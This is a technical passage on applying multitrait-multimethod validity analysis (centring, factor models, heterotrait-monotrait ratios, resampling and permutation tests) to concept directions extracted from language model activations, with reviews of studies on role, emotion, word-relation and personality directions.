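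Subtracting an average over traits has a larger effect on a multitrait-multimethod matrix. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that judged whether a conversation contained enough information to assess a symptom of depression. The matrix had nine symptoms as traits and five judging procedures as methods, with scores for 560 real or simulated participants. They calculated the correlations before and after subtracting each participant's average.

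| Correlation | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Same symptom, different procedures | 0.738 | 0.620 |
| Different symptoms, same procedure | 0.309 | -0.069 |

Some conversations probably covered most symptoms and others covered very few, which would raise every correlation in the matrix. Centring removed this common component, and the gap between the two values grew from 0.429 to 0.689.

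Centring makes a participant's scores add up to zero, so some have to be low when others are high. For nine equally variable scores, the correlations then average $-1/8$, or about -0.13, even if the symptoms are unrelated. The negative value therefore does not show that evidence about one symptom tends to exclude evidence about another. Xu and colleagues warn that centring changes the structure of the correlations.

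The same happens if researchers subtract the average of all the trait directions obtained by one method. If the $t$ centred directions have equal length, the cosines between different traits must average $-1/(t-1)$, which is -0.2 for six traits. A matrix will then tend to pass tests of discriminant validity more easily, partly because centring forces this negative average.

The average also depends on which traits are in the matrix. If five of the six are bad, the average will consist largely of whatever bad traits have in common. Subtracting it removes much of that shared component from the five bad directions but adds the opposite component to the good one, even if the good direction was unrelated to badness before. Researchers who centre directions should also report the uncentred values and check whether their conclusion changes when they leave out one trait at a time.

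## Separating trait, method and shared components

Centring removes the component that the directions for all traits share, but it doesn't show how large that component was. Researchers can estimate its size from the uncentred cosines, because the three kinds of agreement in a multitrait-multimethod matrix contain different mixtures of trait, method and shared components.

### An illustrative model

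Suppose that every direction has length 1, and that the direction for trait $t$ found by method $m$ is a sum of four parts:

$$v_{tm} = a\,g + b\,\tau_t + c\,\mu_m + e\,\varepsilon_{tm}$$

The vector $g$ is common to all traits and methods. The trait vector $\tau_t$ is the same for every method, and the method vector $\mu_m$ is the same for every trait. The noise $\varepsilon_{tm}$ differs for every direction. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so $a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + e^2 = 1$. Real directions will not fit these assumptions exactly, but the model makes it easier to see what each comparison can detect.

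The cosine between two directions of length 1 is their product. Perpendicular vectors have a product of zero, so only the components that both directions contain remain:

| Kind of pair | Components in common | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | Shared, trait | $a^2 + b^2$ |
| Different traits, same method | Shared, method | $a^2 + c^2$ |
| Different traits, different methods | Shared | $a^2$ |

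The last row gives $a^2$ directly. Subtracting it from the first row gives $b^2$, and subtracting it from the second gives $c^2$.

Campbell and Fiske's central comparison is between the first two rows. These rows differ by $(a^2 + b^2) - (a^2 + c^2) = b^2 - c^2$, so the shared component $a^2$ cancels. The comparison tests only whether the trait contributes more than the method, and the result is the same whether $a^2$ is 0 or 0.6.

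Three cases show why this matters. In each, noise makes up the remaining 0.20 of the squared length.

| Case | $a^2$ | $b^2$ | $c^2$ | Same trait, different methods | Different traits, same method | Different traits, different methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct traits | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Method-dominated | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Collapsed | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

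The distinct traits pass easily. The method-dominated directions fail the central comparison because directions for different traits from the same method (0.65) are much more similar than directions for the same trait from different methods (0.25). They still meet the weaker requirement that 0.25 exceed 0.10, which needs only a trait component above zero.

The collapsed directions meet every ordering criterion. Their same-trait agreement of 0.75 is well above zero and exceeds the different-trait agreements of 0.65 and 0.60. It is the highest of the three cases, although the trait component is no larger than in the method-dominated case. If the shared component is badness, such a "sycophancy" direction is mostly a badness direction with a little sycophancy.

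Researchers therefore need to report the level of different-trait cross-method agreement, not only whether the other values exceed it. In the collapsed case, this agreement is 0.60, and it is the only one of the three averages that reveals the problem by itself.

The model also gives every trait the same $b^2$ and every method the same $c^2$, which is unlikely in practice. Marsh and colleagues include a guideline that the average correlation between different traits within a method should be similar across methods, which helps to check the second assumption. For directions, a much higher average within one method suggests that this method has a larger component of its own.

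An overall average can also hide differences of this kind. In the study of school subjects, the same-trait advantage averaged 0.04 but ranged from -0.08 for mathematics and biology to 0.12 for physics and chemistry.

### Good and bad traits in one average

An average can hide the shared component if the matrix contains both good and bad traits. Suppose the collapsed case has three good traits and three bad ones, and the shared component is a good-versus-bad axis, so good traits contain $+a\,g$ and bad traits contain $-a\,g$. The cross-method cosine is then 0.60 between two good traits or two bad traits, but -0.60 between a good trait and a bad one.

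Six traits form 15 pairs. Six of these pairs are on the same side of the axis and nine are on opposite sides, so the signed average is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.60 - 9 \times 0.60}{15} = -0.12$$

A reader who saw only this average would probably conclude that the traits had almost nothing in common. The within-method average would be -0.07, because the method component adds 0.05 to every pair. Same-trait agreement would still be 0.75, because both directions in each pair are on the same side. The central comparison would show same-trait agreement ahead by 0.82, although the trait component is only 0.15.

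Taking absolute values of the cosines solves most of this problem. The average is then 0.60 for pairs from different methods and 0.59 for pairs from the same method. But absolute values never cancel, so even unrelated directions have an average above zero. That average would be roughly 0.08 to 0.13 in the rescaled spaces described earlier, where random cosines are typically 0.10 to 0.16 in size.

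It is more informative to average the two groups of pairs separately. Let $S$ be the average cross-method cosine for pairs on the same side and $O$ the average for pairs on opposite sides. A good-versus-bad axis raises $S$ and lowers $O$ by the same amount. A component that points the same way for all traits, such as "not the usual assistant", raises both. The two sizes are therefore

$$a^2_{\text{evaluative}} = \frac{S - O}{2}, \qquad a^2_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{S + O}{2}$$

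If $S$ is 0.60 and $O$ is -0.40, the evaluative component is 0.50 and the uniform component is 0.10. Researchers who sorted the traits after seeing the cosines could choose the groups that make the evaluative component look largest.

### Factor models

Psychologists usually separate the components with a confirmatory factor model, a statistical model in which unobserved quantities, called factors, produce the observed scores. The researcher decides in advance which factors affect which measures. In the most direct version, each score depends on one trait factor, one method factor and an error:

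$$y_{tm} = \lambda_{tm} T_t + \kappa_{tm} M_m + e_{tm}$$

The loadings $\lambda_{tm}$ and $\kappa_{tm}$ determine how strongly the measure responds to its trait and its method. Trait factors can correlate with one another, and so can method factors, but the model assumes that traits are uncorrelated with methods. *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement* gives the covariance matrix that follows from these assumptions:

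$$\Sigma = \Lambda_T \Psi_T \Lambda_T^\top + \Lambda_M \Psi_M \Lambda_M^\top + \Theta$$

Here $\Lambda_T$ and $\Lambda_M$ contain the loadings, $\Psi_T$ and $\Psi_M$ the factor variances and covariances, and $\Theta$ the error variances. Software adjusts these quantities to make $\Sigma$ match the observed matrix as closely as possible.

The model has no separate term for a component shared by everything. Such a component has to appear as a correlation between the traits or between the methods, and the data may not determine which. If all the loadings equal 1, the collapsed case has at least two exact solutions:

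| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each trait factor | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Covariance between trait factors | 0.60 | 0 |
| Variance of each method factor | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Covariance between method factors | 0 | 0.60 |

Both solutions reproduce the values of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.60. In solution A, the traits correlate at 0.80 and the methods are unrelated. In solution B, the traits are unrelated and the methods correlate at 0.92. Any amount can move from one set of covariances to the other without changing the fit, so the model is not identified, meaning that the data do not determine its parameter values.

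Directions for evil and sycophancy may resemble each other because the network represents the two traits similarly, or because every method relied on prompts with the same flaw. Including both good and bad traits helps, since a flaw that pushes all directions the same way cannot make some cosines positive and others negative. But a flaw that pushes the directions for good and bad traits opposite ways would produce the same pattern of cosines as an evaluative axis in the network.

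### Why the models often fail

Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, proposed a factor model that is identified in some situations where others are not. Eid notes that older models lack a unique solution in some cases, including when the loadings are equal, and that this may explain many failures in practice. The fitting program may not converge, or it may return an impossible estimate, such as a negative variance.

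These failures are common. Brannick and Spector, in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, fitted the full model to 18 published correlation matrices and had estimation problems with all but one. In their simulations, a trivial error in specifying one parameter could prevent the program from converging. According to Marsh and colleagues, the model can fail even on data simulated to fit it, and experts still disagree about which alternative to use.

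One alternative, the correlated-uniqueness model, has no method factors. It represents method effects by letting the errors of measures that share a method correlate. Eid reports that this model gave proper solutions in most applications. But it cannot represent similarity between methods, so in the collapsed case it would give solution A by assumption. It also combines method effects with random error, which can make measures look less reliable than they are.

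Eid's alternative uses one fewer method factor than there are methods. The researcher chooses one method as a reference and uses its error-free scores for a trait to predict another method's error-free scores for the same trait. The share of variance that the reference predicts is called consistency, and the remainder is method specificity.

The same calculation works for directions. In the case of distinct traits, every direction has a reliability of 0.80, so correcting the same-trait cosine of 0.60 for noise gives $0.60/0.80 = 0.75$. If system-prompted answers are the reference, 56% ($0.75^2$) of the squared length of the noise-free story direction lies along the noise-free reference direction. The other 44% is specific to stories relative to system prompts.

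This model avoids the ambiguity by treating one method as the reference instead of treating all methods alike. Anything specific to the reference method counts as part of the trait, so if the reference uses flawed system prompts, a better method would look biased. Choosing a reference makes most sense when researchers have an independent reason to trust one method. Otherwise, they can repeat the analysis with each method as the reference.

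Eid describes a third version, in which each person's method effects must add up to zero. If one method scores someone too high, the others must score them too low by the same total. There is no obvious reason why the errors from two differently flawed sets of prompts would cancel out in this way.

Kiers, Takane and ten Berge (1996), in *The Analysis of Multitrait-Multimethod Matrices via Constrained Components Analysis*, argued that no alternative factor model had fully solved the problem of improper solutions. They proposed replacing factors with components, which are weighted sums of the observed measures. Components suit concept directions because a weighted sum of directions is itself a direction that researchers can project texts onto.

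### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio needs no fitted model. It divides the average agreement between two traits by the average agreement within each trait:

$$\mathrm{HTMT}_{tu} = \frac{\bar r_{tu}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{tt}\;\bar r_{uu}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{tu}$ is the average correlation between measures of trait $t$ and measures of trait $u$, and $\bar r_{tt}$ is the average correlation between different measures of trait $t$. *A perspective on using partial least squares structural equation modelling in data* (Ringle, Sarstedt and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.85 as the usual limit on the ratio for distinct concepts and 0.90 for very similar ones. A ratio above the limit suggests the measures do not separate the traits.

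In the illustrative model, the ratio is $a^2/(a^2 + b^2)$ if the average between traits includes only pairs from different methods. Averaging a trait's directions over a very large number of methods would cancel the method components and the noise, leaving $a\,g + b\,\tau_t$. The ratio is the cosine between the averages for two different traits.

| Case | Ratio, different-method pairs only | Ratio, all pairs between traits (three methods) |
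|---|---|---|
| Distinct traits | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Method-dominated | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| Collapsed | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The last column shows the result of applying the standard formula unchanged. Business researchers designed it for questionnaires, where each measure is a separate question about only one trait. In a crossed matrix, sycophancy and malice each have a direction from stories, so the average between traits includes pairs that share a method. With $m$ methods, these pairs add $c^2/m$ to the average.

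Neither version is enough by itself. The first ignores the method component, so the method-dominated directions pass. The collapsed directions pass both versions if the limit is 0.85, even though most of what each direction measures is common to all the traits. Researchers should therefore report the ratio itself, because there is no particular justification for applying a limit borrowed from questionnaires to directions.

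The signs of the correlations can also distort the ratio. Ringle and colleagues showed this in surveys of 5,368 German consumers, using four questions about trust in a company and four about the perceived cost of switching to another. When all the questions ran in the same direction, the ratio was 0.848. In a second sample, one trust question had a reversed scale, and the ratio rose to 1.703. In a third, one question for each concept had a reversed scale, and the ratio was undefined because it required the square root of a negative number.

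Using absolute correlations brought the second and third values to 0.885 and 0.865. Absolute values also suit directions for good and bad traits, since cosines of -0.60 and 0.60 show the same amount of overlap. The ratio also assumes that all measures of a trait reflect it equally well, so a noisy method can distort the ratio.

### When components multiply

The illustrative model adds components together, but a change of method may instead reduce all similarities by the same proportion. Schmitt and Stults criticise ordinary factor models for missing such interactions between traits and methods, and suggest direct-product models as a possible solution. In these models, the agreement between different traits measured by different methods is the similarity between the traits multiplied by the similarity between the methods.

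Suppose two traits have a cosine of 0.80 within each of two distant layers, and directions for the same trait have a cosine of 0.30 between the layers. The multiplicative model predicts a cosine of $0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.24$ between different traits at different layers. Researchers using the additive model would estimate a shared component of 0.24, a trait component of 0.06 and a method component of 0.56. They would attribute most of the similarity within a layer to the method, although the traits overlap heavily at both layers. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio correctly gives $0.24/0.30 = 0.80$, the cosine between the traits within each layer.

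Layers that use different coordinates give low cosines for every pair, so a low cosine between different traits measured by different methods is reassuring only if same-trait agreement across methods is reasonably high.

Researchers can compare the two models after correcting the cosines for noise. Let $x$ be the corrected same-trait cross-method value and $y$ the corrected different-trait within-method value. The additive model predicts a different-trait cross-method value of $x + y - 1$, and the product model predicts $xy$. For the distinct traits, the predictions are 0.125 and 0.28, and a large set of texts could distinguish them. For the collapsed traits, they are 0.75 and 0.76, so the data would do little to show which model fits better.

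### Separate components for extraction method, prompt source and layer

When a method consists of an extraction method, a prompt source and a layer, a single method component cannot separate their effects. In a crossed design, researchers can give each part its own component and add components for combinations, such as one trait in one source. The cosine between two directions is still the sum of the components they share.

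In a new example, the squared sizes are 0.10 for the shared component, 0.35 for the trait, 0.15 for the prompt source, 0.05 for the extraction method and 0.10 for the layer. The combination of trait and source adds 0.10, and noise adds 0.15. The table gives the cosines for pairs that differ in both extraction method and layer.

| | Same prompt source | Different prompt sources |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | 0.70 | 0.45 |
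| Different traits | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Sharing a source raises the cosine between two directions by 0.15 when they represent different traits and by 0.25 when they represent the same trait. The 0.15 comes from a feature that the source adds to every direction, such as a storytelling style. The extra 0.10 for the same trait could arise because stories bring out a particular form of it, such as cruelty for pleasure in the case of evil.

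Moskvoretskii and colleagues varied the kind of text for only one trait, so they could not separate these two explanations for the low cosines between their evil directions. With a second trait, they could have estimated the source component from the lower row of such a table.

The extra 0.10 may also be random error. If each trait has only one set of stories, chance features of that set affect every direction computed from it, whatever the extraction method or layer. In the table, their effect looks the same as a real interaction between trait and source. A second, independent set of stories for each trait would distinguish the two, because a real interaction would appear in both sets.

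Psychologists estimate such quantities with crossed random-effects models, which divide the variation in scores among several factors at once. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* recommends them for extending multitrait-multimethod analysis to more complicated designs. The usual calculation treats the levels of a factor as a random sample, which poorly describes three deliberately chosen prompt sources or an early, a middle and a late layer.

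Three prompt sources are also too few to estimate the variance between sources precisely. If the effects of the sources on a score follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for their variance runs from about a quarter to about 40 times the estimate. Researchers therefore cannot say much about prompt sources beyond the three they used.

### From correlations to cosines

These procedures were designed for correlations between people's scores, but they apply with little change to score correlations between directions. A factor model can then give standard errors and tests of fit, provided the texts are independent. These standard errors don't include the error from extracting the directions, because the model treats the directions as fixed.

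A table of cosine similarities has the same mathematical form as a correlation matrix, so a program can fit trait and method factors to it by least squares. However, the usual statistical tests of fit do not apply, because they require a sample size and the cosines are not calculated across a sample of people or texts. Using the number of coordinates, such as 4,096, as the sample size would be wrong because the coordinates are fixed parts of the network, not independent observations.

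The identification problem also applies to cosine matrices, because solutions A and B fit a cosine matrix as well as they fit a correlation matrix. Subtracting average cosines, computing the heterotrait-monotrait ratio and dividing into several components are safer choices because they need no sample size. Their uncertainty has to be estimated by resampling.

Researchers working with directions have an advantage over psychologists, who can't observe a factor directly. The researchers can estimate a good-versus-bad axis by reversing the directions for bad traits and then averaging all the directions. They can then see which texts score high on this axis, or remove it and compare what remains.

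The length of such an average overstates the size of the shared component, because some trait and method components survive the averaging. If the distinct-trait case has six good traits and three methods, the squared length of the average is

$$a^2 + \frac{b^2}{6} + \frac{c^2}{3} + \frac{e^2}{18} = 0.26$$

but the shared component is only 0.10. The average vector is useful for finding out what the component represents, while the different-trait cross-method cosines give a better estimate of its size.

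### Resampling texts and traits

A matrix with six traits, three prompt sources, one extraction method and one layer has 18 directions but 153 cosines. If the stories for sycophancy are unusual, they affect 17 of those cosines: two same-trait values, five within-method values and ten that share neither trait nor method. A test that treats the 153 values as independent will therefore overstate the certainty of the result.

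The bootstrap avoids this assumption by repeating the whole analysis on resampled texts. For each set of texts, researchers draw a new sample of the same size, with replacement. They extract all the directions again, recalculate the cosines and record the quantity of interest, such as $b^2 - c^2$. A thousand or more repetitions show how much that quantity varies with the choice of texts.

The resampling has to follow the way the researchers collected the texts:

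- If several extraction methods or layers use the same texts, each resample must supply all of them.
- If every trait uses the same questions, researchers should resample the questions and keep each question's answers for all traits together.
- If several texts come from one topic or story premise, they should stay together as well.

Resampling directions also lowers their cosines, because each new direction contains the original noise plus a similar amount of new noise. If all the noise in the distinct-trait case comes from the choice of texts, the squared length of a resampled direction rises from 1.0 to about 1.2, and the average same-trait cosine falls from 0.60 to about 0.50. An interval taken directly from the resampled cosines could therefore exclude the observed cosine.

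They can correct for this by measuring the average drop and adding it back. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio is less affected because the extra noise lowers its numerator and denominator in the same proportion.

Resampling texts does not show whether the result depends on the choice of traits. Researchers can resample the traits too, but with six traits, each resample contains only about four different ones on average, and two copies of the same trait do not count as different traits. With so few traits, leaving out one at a time is easier to interpret. If the advantage of same-trait agreement disappears when warmth is left out, for example, the conclusion is largely about warmth. Prompt sources can be checked the same way.

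### Permuting trait labels

A permutation test compares the observed result with results from shuffled labels. Segal, Braun and colleagues (2019), in *Tests of Matrix Structure for Construct Validation*, used one to check whether questions intended to measure the same trait correlate more strongly with one another than with other questions. Their statistic depends on the average correlation within the intended groups minus the average between groups. They shuffle the labels of the questions many times, recalculate the statistic each time, and compute

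$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a result at least as extreme}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

Shuffling labels keeps each question's correlations together, so the test accounts for the dependence between correlations that share a question. Segal and colleagues applied it to 31 personality questions answered by 7,215 Americans over 50. The test supported the five intended groups as a whole (p < 0.0001). Separate tests supported neuroticism, extroversion, agreeableness and openness, but not conscientiousness (p = 0.11).

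To correct for running five tests, they compared each group's result with the largest result for any group in each shuffle. The same correction would suit a matrix of directions when researchers want to test each trait separately.

In the permutation test, researchers have to find evidence against the assumption that the labels do not matter. A factor model's test of fit instead assumes that the model fits, so a failure to find a discrepancy counts in the theory's favour. This test can reject a model for small discrepancies when the sample is large, and can fail to reject a bad model when the sample is small.

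Researchers who shuffle the labels in a matrix of directions should shuffle only the trait labels, and only within each method. The sycophancy direction from stories might become "malice", for example, but it would still be a direction from stories. This changes only the matching of traits across methods, and the different-trait within-method average stays exactly the same. Shuffling all 18 labels freely would destroy the method effects along with the trait effects, so a strong result could come from either.

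If several extraction methods or layers use the same texts, each shuffle should give all their directions for a given concept the same new label. Treating each method or layer as separate would create many more possible shuffles without adding independent evidence.

Small designs may have too few possible label shuffles for the test to reach a low p-value. With three traits and two methods, there are only six ways to match the labels, so the p-value cannot fall below $1/6$. Four traits and two methods give 24 ways and a minimum of about 0.04. Six traits and three methods give $720^2 = 518{,}400$ ways.

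The restricted test only detects whether $b^2$ is above zero, so the method-dominated directions could pass it with a very small p-value. To test whether $b^2$ exceeds $c^2$, which is the central comparison, researchers need the bootstrap interval for $b^2 - c^2$.

A shared evaluative axis can also make the permutation result look stronger than it should. In the collapsed case with three good and three bad traits, same-trait agreement averages about 0.03 when the labels are shuffled, compared with the observed 0.75. Most of that difference arises because the shuffle often pairs a good trait with a bad one.

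Shuffling good and bad traits separately gives a fairer comparison. The average cosine after shuffling is then 0.65, because one pair in three matches by chance and has a cosine of 0.75, while the others have a cosine of 0.60. With three prompt sources, there are still 1,296 ways to match the labels, which is enough for a useful test. A small p-value would now be evidence that directions carry information about the particular trait beyond whether it is good or bad, but the difference of only 0.10 between 0.65 and 0.75 would suggest that they carry little of it.

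## Published comparisons that vary both concept and method

As of December 2026, no published study seems to contain a complete Campbell-Fiske matrix of concept directions. Researchers have mostly applied the procedure to models' outputs. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared models' scores on two personality questionnaires. For discriminant validity, it required a trait's correlation across the two questionnaires to exceed its correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted the criteria to 56 benchmarks by correlating their rankings of models. Zhang and colleagues adapted them to the scores of personas. The evidence on directions comes from studies that filled in part of a matrix, mostly for other purposes.

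### Roles and emotions in nearly complete matrices

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) comes closest to the full multitrait-multimethod design, and cites Campbell and Fiske for part of it. The study uses six occupations in place of traits: mergers lawyer, professor of corporate law, general professor, administrative assistant, athlete and cashier. The researchers extracted a direction for each role from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

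The researchers used a system prompt to assign the model the role, then had it answer 90 questions, 15 from the role's own field and 75 from the fields of the other five roles. For each question, they subtracted the activation under the default prompt from the activation under the role prompt. They averaged these differences separately for the own-field and other-field questions, which gave two directions per role. The two question groups are the methods in this matrix. They repeated the extraction 30 times with newly sampled answers.

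| Cosine similarity | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Same role, different groups of questions | 0.791 | 0.772 |
| Different roles, different groups of questions | 0.372 | 0.551 |
| Two pairs of similar roles, same group of questions | 0.51 to 0.65 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| Repeated extraction, own-field questions | 0.893 | 0.812 |
| Repeated extraction, other-field questions | 0.964 | 0.956 |

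The third row is the only within-method evidence. It covers the two pairs of roles that the researchers chose to be hard to separate (the two law roles and the two professors). The values are the cosines of the published angles. The other 13 pairs are missing.

Those angles are between averages of 30 extractions, which contain very little sampling error, while the values in the first row come from single extractions. Correcting the first row for attenuation raises its values to about 0.85 for Qwen and 0.88 for Llama. On average, then, both models pass Campbell and Fiske's central comparison even against similar roles, though Llama passes by a much smaller margin.

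The averages hide a failure for the cashier role in Llama. Only 20% of the cashier's other-field directions were closest to the cashier's own-field average, whereas the other five roles matched correctly every time. The cashier direction therefore fails the weaker requirement that same-trait agreement exceed different-trait agreement in the same cross-method block.

A large shared component seems to be responsible. The average of the six role directions accounts for 65% to 84% of the squared length of each Llama direction, and for 36% to 76% in Qwen. When the researchers removed this average, every cashier direction matched correctly. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio, computed from pairs from different methods, is 0.47 for Qwen and 0.71 for Llama, so the Llama directions are not far from the collapsed case described earlier.

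Every direction is a contrast with the default assistant, so the shared component may represent taking on any role. The researchers ruled out answer length and the format instruction, but did not identify what the component represents. In Qwen, the role prompts also replace a line identifying the model, so the directions may partly represent the absence of that line.

Shared questions make the test slightly harder to pass. The lawyer's own-field direction and the cashier's other-field direction both use the lawyer's 15 questions, while the two directions for a single role have no questions in common. The overlap probably raises the different-role values.

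The two methods otherwise use the same system prompt, calculation and layer, so any mannerism that the prompt produces will affect both directions for a role. Llama named its role ("As a corporate M&A lawyer") in 20% to 28% of the answers used for extraction. This could make a role's two directions agree because they contain the same job title. The effect seems limited, because directions rebuilt without those answers had cosines of at least 0.945 with the originals.

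*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) reports a smaller matrix with a worse result. The traits are anger, happiness, sadness and surprise in Moshi, an open speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. Kuli fed the model recordings of ten speakers and subtracted the average activation for neutral speech from the average for each emotion. Each of the two methods uses a different half of the speakers, so the change of method is again small.

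At layer 24, the anger directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.65, but anger from one half and surprise from the other had a cosine of 0.60. For happiness, the corresponding values were 0.60 and 0.59. A difference of 0.01 could easily depend on which speakers were in which half, and there are 126 ways to divide ten speakers equally. Sadness was much more distinct. The cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

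Anger and happiness also fail the stricter comparison. When Kuli built both directions from all ten speakers, their cosine was 0.69, higher than either emotion's agreement with itself across speakers. Kuli attributes about a third of the similarity between emotions in the full set to shared speakers. Some of that third may come from the neutral recordings instead, because building two directions from the same speakers means subtracting the same neutral average for both.

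The model may still represent these emotions separately. At the same layer, a linear probe distinguished anger, happiness and surprise with 68% accuracy in speakers it had not been trained on, compared with 33% by chance. The matrix is therefore evidence that these difference-in-means directions do not measure three separate emotions, though directions extracted by another method might.

### Function vectors and the format of a prompt

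*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) varies the form of the task, not just the speaker or the subject of a question. Its traits are seven relations between words: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each prompt gives a few examples of a relation, such as hot and cold for antonym, and leaves the last one for the model to complete.

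The methods differ in prompt source and in how the researchers chose which parts of the network to use. The prompts came in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each combination of relation and format had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. The study covered two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

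Attention in each layer consists of many separate units called heads, and each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of a few heads that help the model perform the task. To find these heads, researchers use activation patching. They scramble the examples in a prompt, for instance by pairing "house" with "cold", so that the relation disappears. They then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measure the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

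$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \text{scrambled prompt, head replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{scrambled prompt})$$

Opiełka and colleagues averaged this effect over all the relations and formats and kept the heads with the highest averages.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same kind of format had a mean cosine of 0.90. About six in seven of these pairs involve different relations, so this figure mostly measures agreement between different traits within one method. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open questions and multiple choice. Agreement on the same trait across methods is therefore close to 0, so they fail even the requirement for convergent validity.

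Function vectors might cluster by format because the model has to write a letter in multiple choice and a word in open questions. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice prompts that asked for the word, and the vectors still clustered by format.

Function vectors contain information about the relation. Among multiple-choice prompts, vectors from the three heads that mattered in every format clustered by relation. But even those heads gave nearly perpendicular vectors for the same relation in open questions and multiple choice. In the component model's terms, relation and format combine, so the vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple choice" and share little with the vectors for antonyms in other formats.

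The 0.90 is not directly comparable with cosines between differences in means. A function vector is a sum of raw outputs with no neutral baseline subtracted, so it keeps everything those heads output in a given format. Subtracting each format's average would remove much of the similarity, but it would also force some of the remaining cosines within a format to be negative.

Changing the format has much less effect when the texts inside it stay the same. Scherbakov and colleagues compared ten pairs of story formats in Qwen3-8B, and for nine of them the mean cosine between directions for the same concept ranged from 0.918 to 0.972. The researchers averaged activations over only the story's tokens, and the surrounding text was identical on both sides of each contrast, so the subtraction cancelled much of its effect.

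Some of these averages are lower than the 0.943 cosine between the warmth and empathy directions in the same model, so even a same-trait cosine above 0.9 can't be judged by itself.

### Representational similarity analysis

Opiełka and colleagues built a second kind of vector from heads chosen because they represent a relation the same way across formats. They found these heads with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that compares a table of observed similarities with a table of expected ones. Like multitrait-multimethod analysis, RSA works with similarities between pairs, but it is used to answer a less specific question.

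For each head, the researchers calculated the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They made a second table in which $D_{ij}$ is 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ use the same relation and 0 if they do not. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two tables:

$$\text{score} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\left(\cos(v_i, v_j),\; D_{ij}\right), \qquad i < j$$

A high score means that prompts with the same relation tend to have the highest cosines. The 1,050 prompts form 550,725 pairs of four kinds:

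| Relation | Format | Number of pairs | $D_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 25,725 | 1 |
| Same | Different | 52,500 | 1 |
| Different | Same | 157,500 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 315,000 | 0 |

A third of the pairs counted as having the same relation also have the same format, so part of a head's score can come from pairs that don't measure agreement across formats.

The score also cannot replace Campbell and Fiske's central comparison. Only 14% of the pairs have the same relation, so a head scores at most about 0.60, when every same-relation pair ranks above every other pair. Suppose a head's cosines follow the three illustrative cases from the component model, with only slight variation within each kind of pair. The distinct and collapsed traits would both score 0.60, because a component that raises all the cosines equally doesn't change their ranks. The method-dominated traits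 would still score about 0.33, although agreement between different traits within a method is far higher than their same-trait agreement.

Researchers can avoid these problems by comparing the second and third rows of the table directly and reporting the average in the fourth. This requires only the data that RSA already uses.

Opiełka and colleagues call the vectors built from the high-scoring heads concept vectors. In Llama 3.1 70B, these vectors clustered by relation across formats. Vectors from the same kind of format still had a mean cosine of 0.55, so format still affected them. We would also need the mean cosine for the same relation in different formats to apply the central comparison.

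The larger problem is that the researchers chose the heads by the property they were testing. Of the 5,120 heads in Llama 3.1 70B, they kept the five whose outputs were most similar for the same relation, so vectors from those heads were bound to cluster by relation better than vectors from most others. It would be fairer to choose the heads using some of the relations and formats and calculate the matrix for the rest.

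The negative result for function vectors does not have this weakness, because activation patching selects heads for their effect on the answer. The two procedures found almost entirely different heads. In Llama 3.1 70B, the two top-20 lists shared no heads, and the two top-100 lists shared six. Function vectors and concept vectors were also perpendicular within the same format. The methods therefore agreed poorly on the same trait here too, though different heads may write to different parts of the residual stream even when they represent the same relation.

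### Big Five directions from three token positions

Researchers can change the text by using prompts in different formats, or they can take activations from different places in the same text. Frising and Balcells (2025) did the latter in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* for the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They turned the explanations into character descriptions, then had the model answer ten general questions as each character described.

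The researchers extracted directions from the last token of the prompt, the average over the prompt and the average over the model's answer. At each of these three positions, they used both linear regression on the characters' trait scores and singular value decomposition, the calculation behind principal component analysis, which ignores the scores. Five traits, three positions and two methods would give a complete matrix of 30 directions at each layer.

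Frising and Balcells describe the regression directions at layer 18 as reasonably aligned across positions for the same trait, with little overlap between traits. Campbell and Fiske's criteria require this pattern.

Singular value decomposition gave nearly the opposite result. Its directions for different traits tended to align, but its directions from different positions were almost perpendicular to each other and to the regression directions from the last token. This clear failure is probably due to the extraction method rather than the traits, because the largest variation in the activations need not be related to personality and can have a different source at each position. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* also found poor agreement between difference in means and principal component analysis for five traits, including agreeableness.

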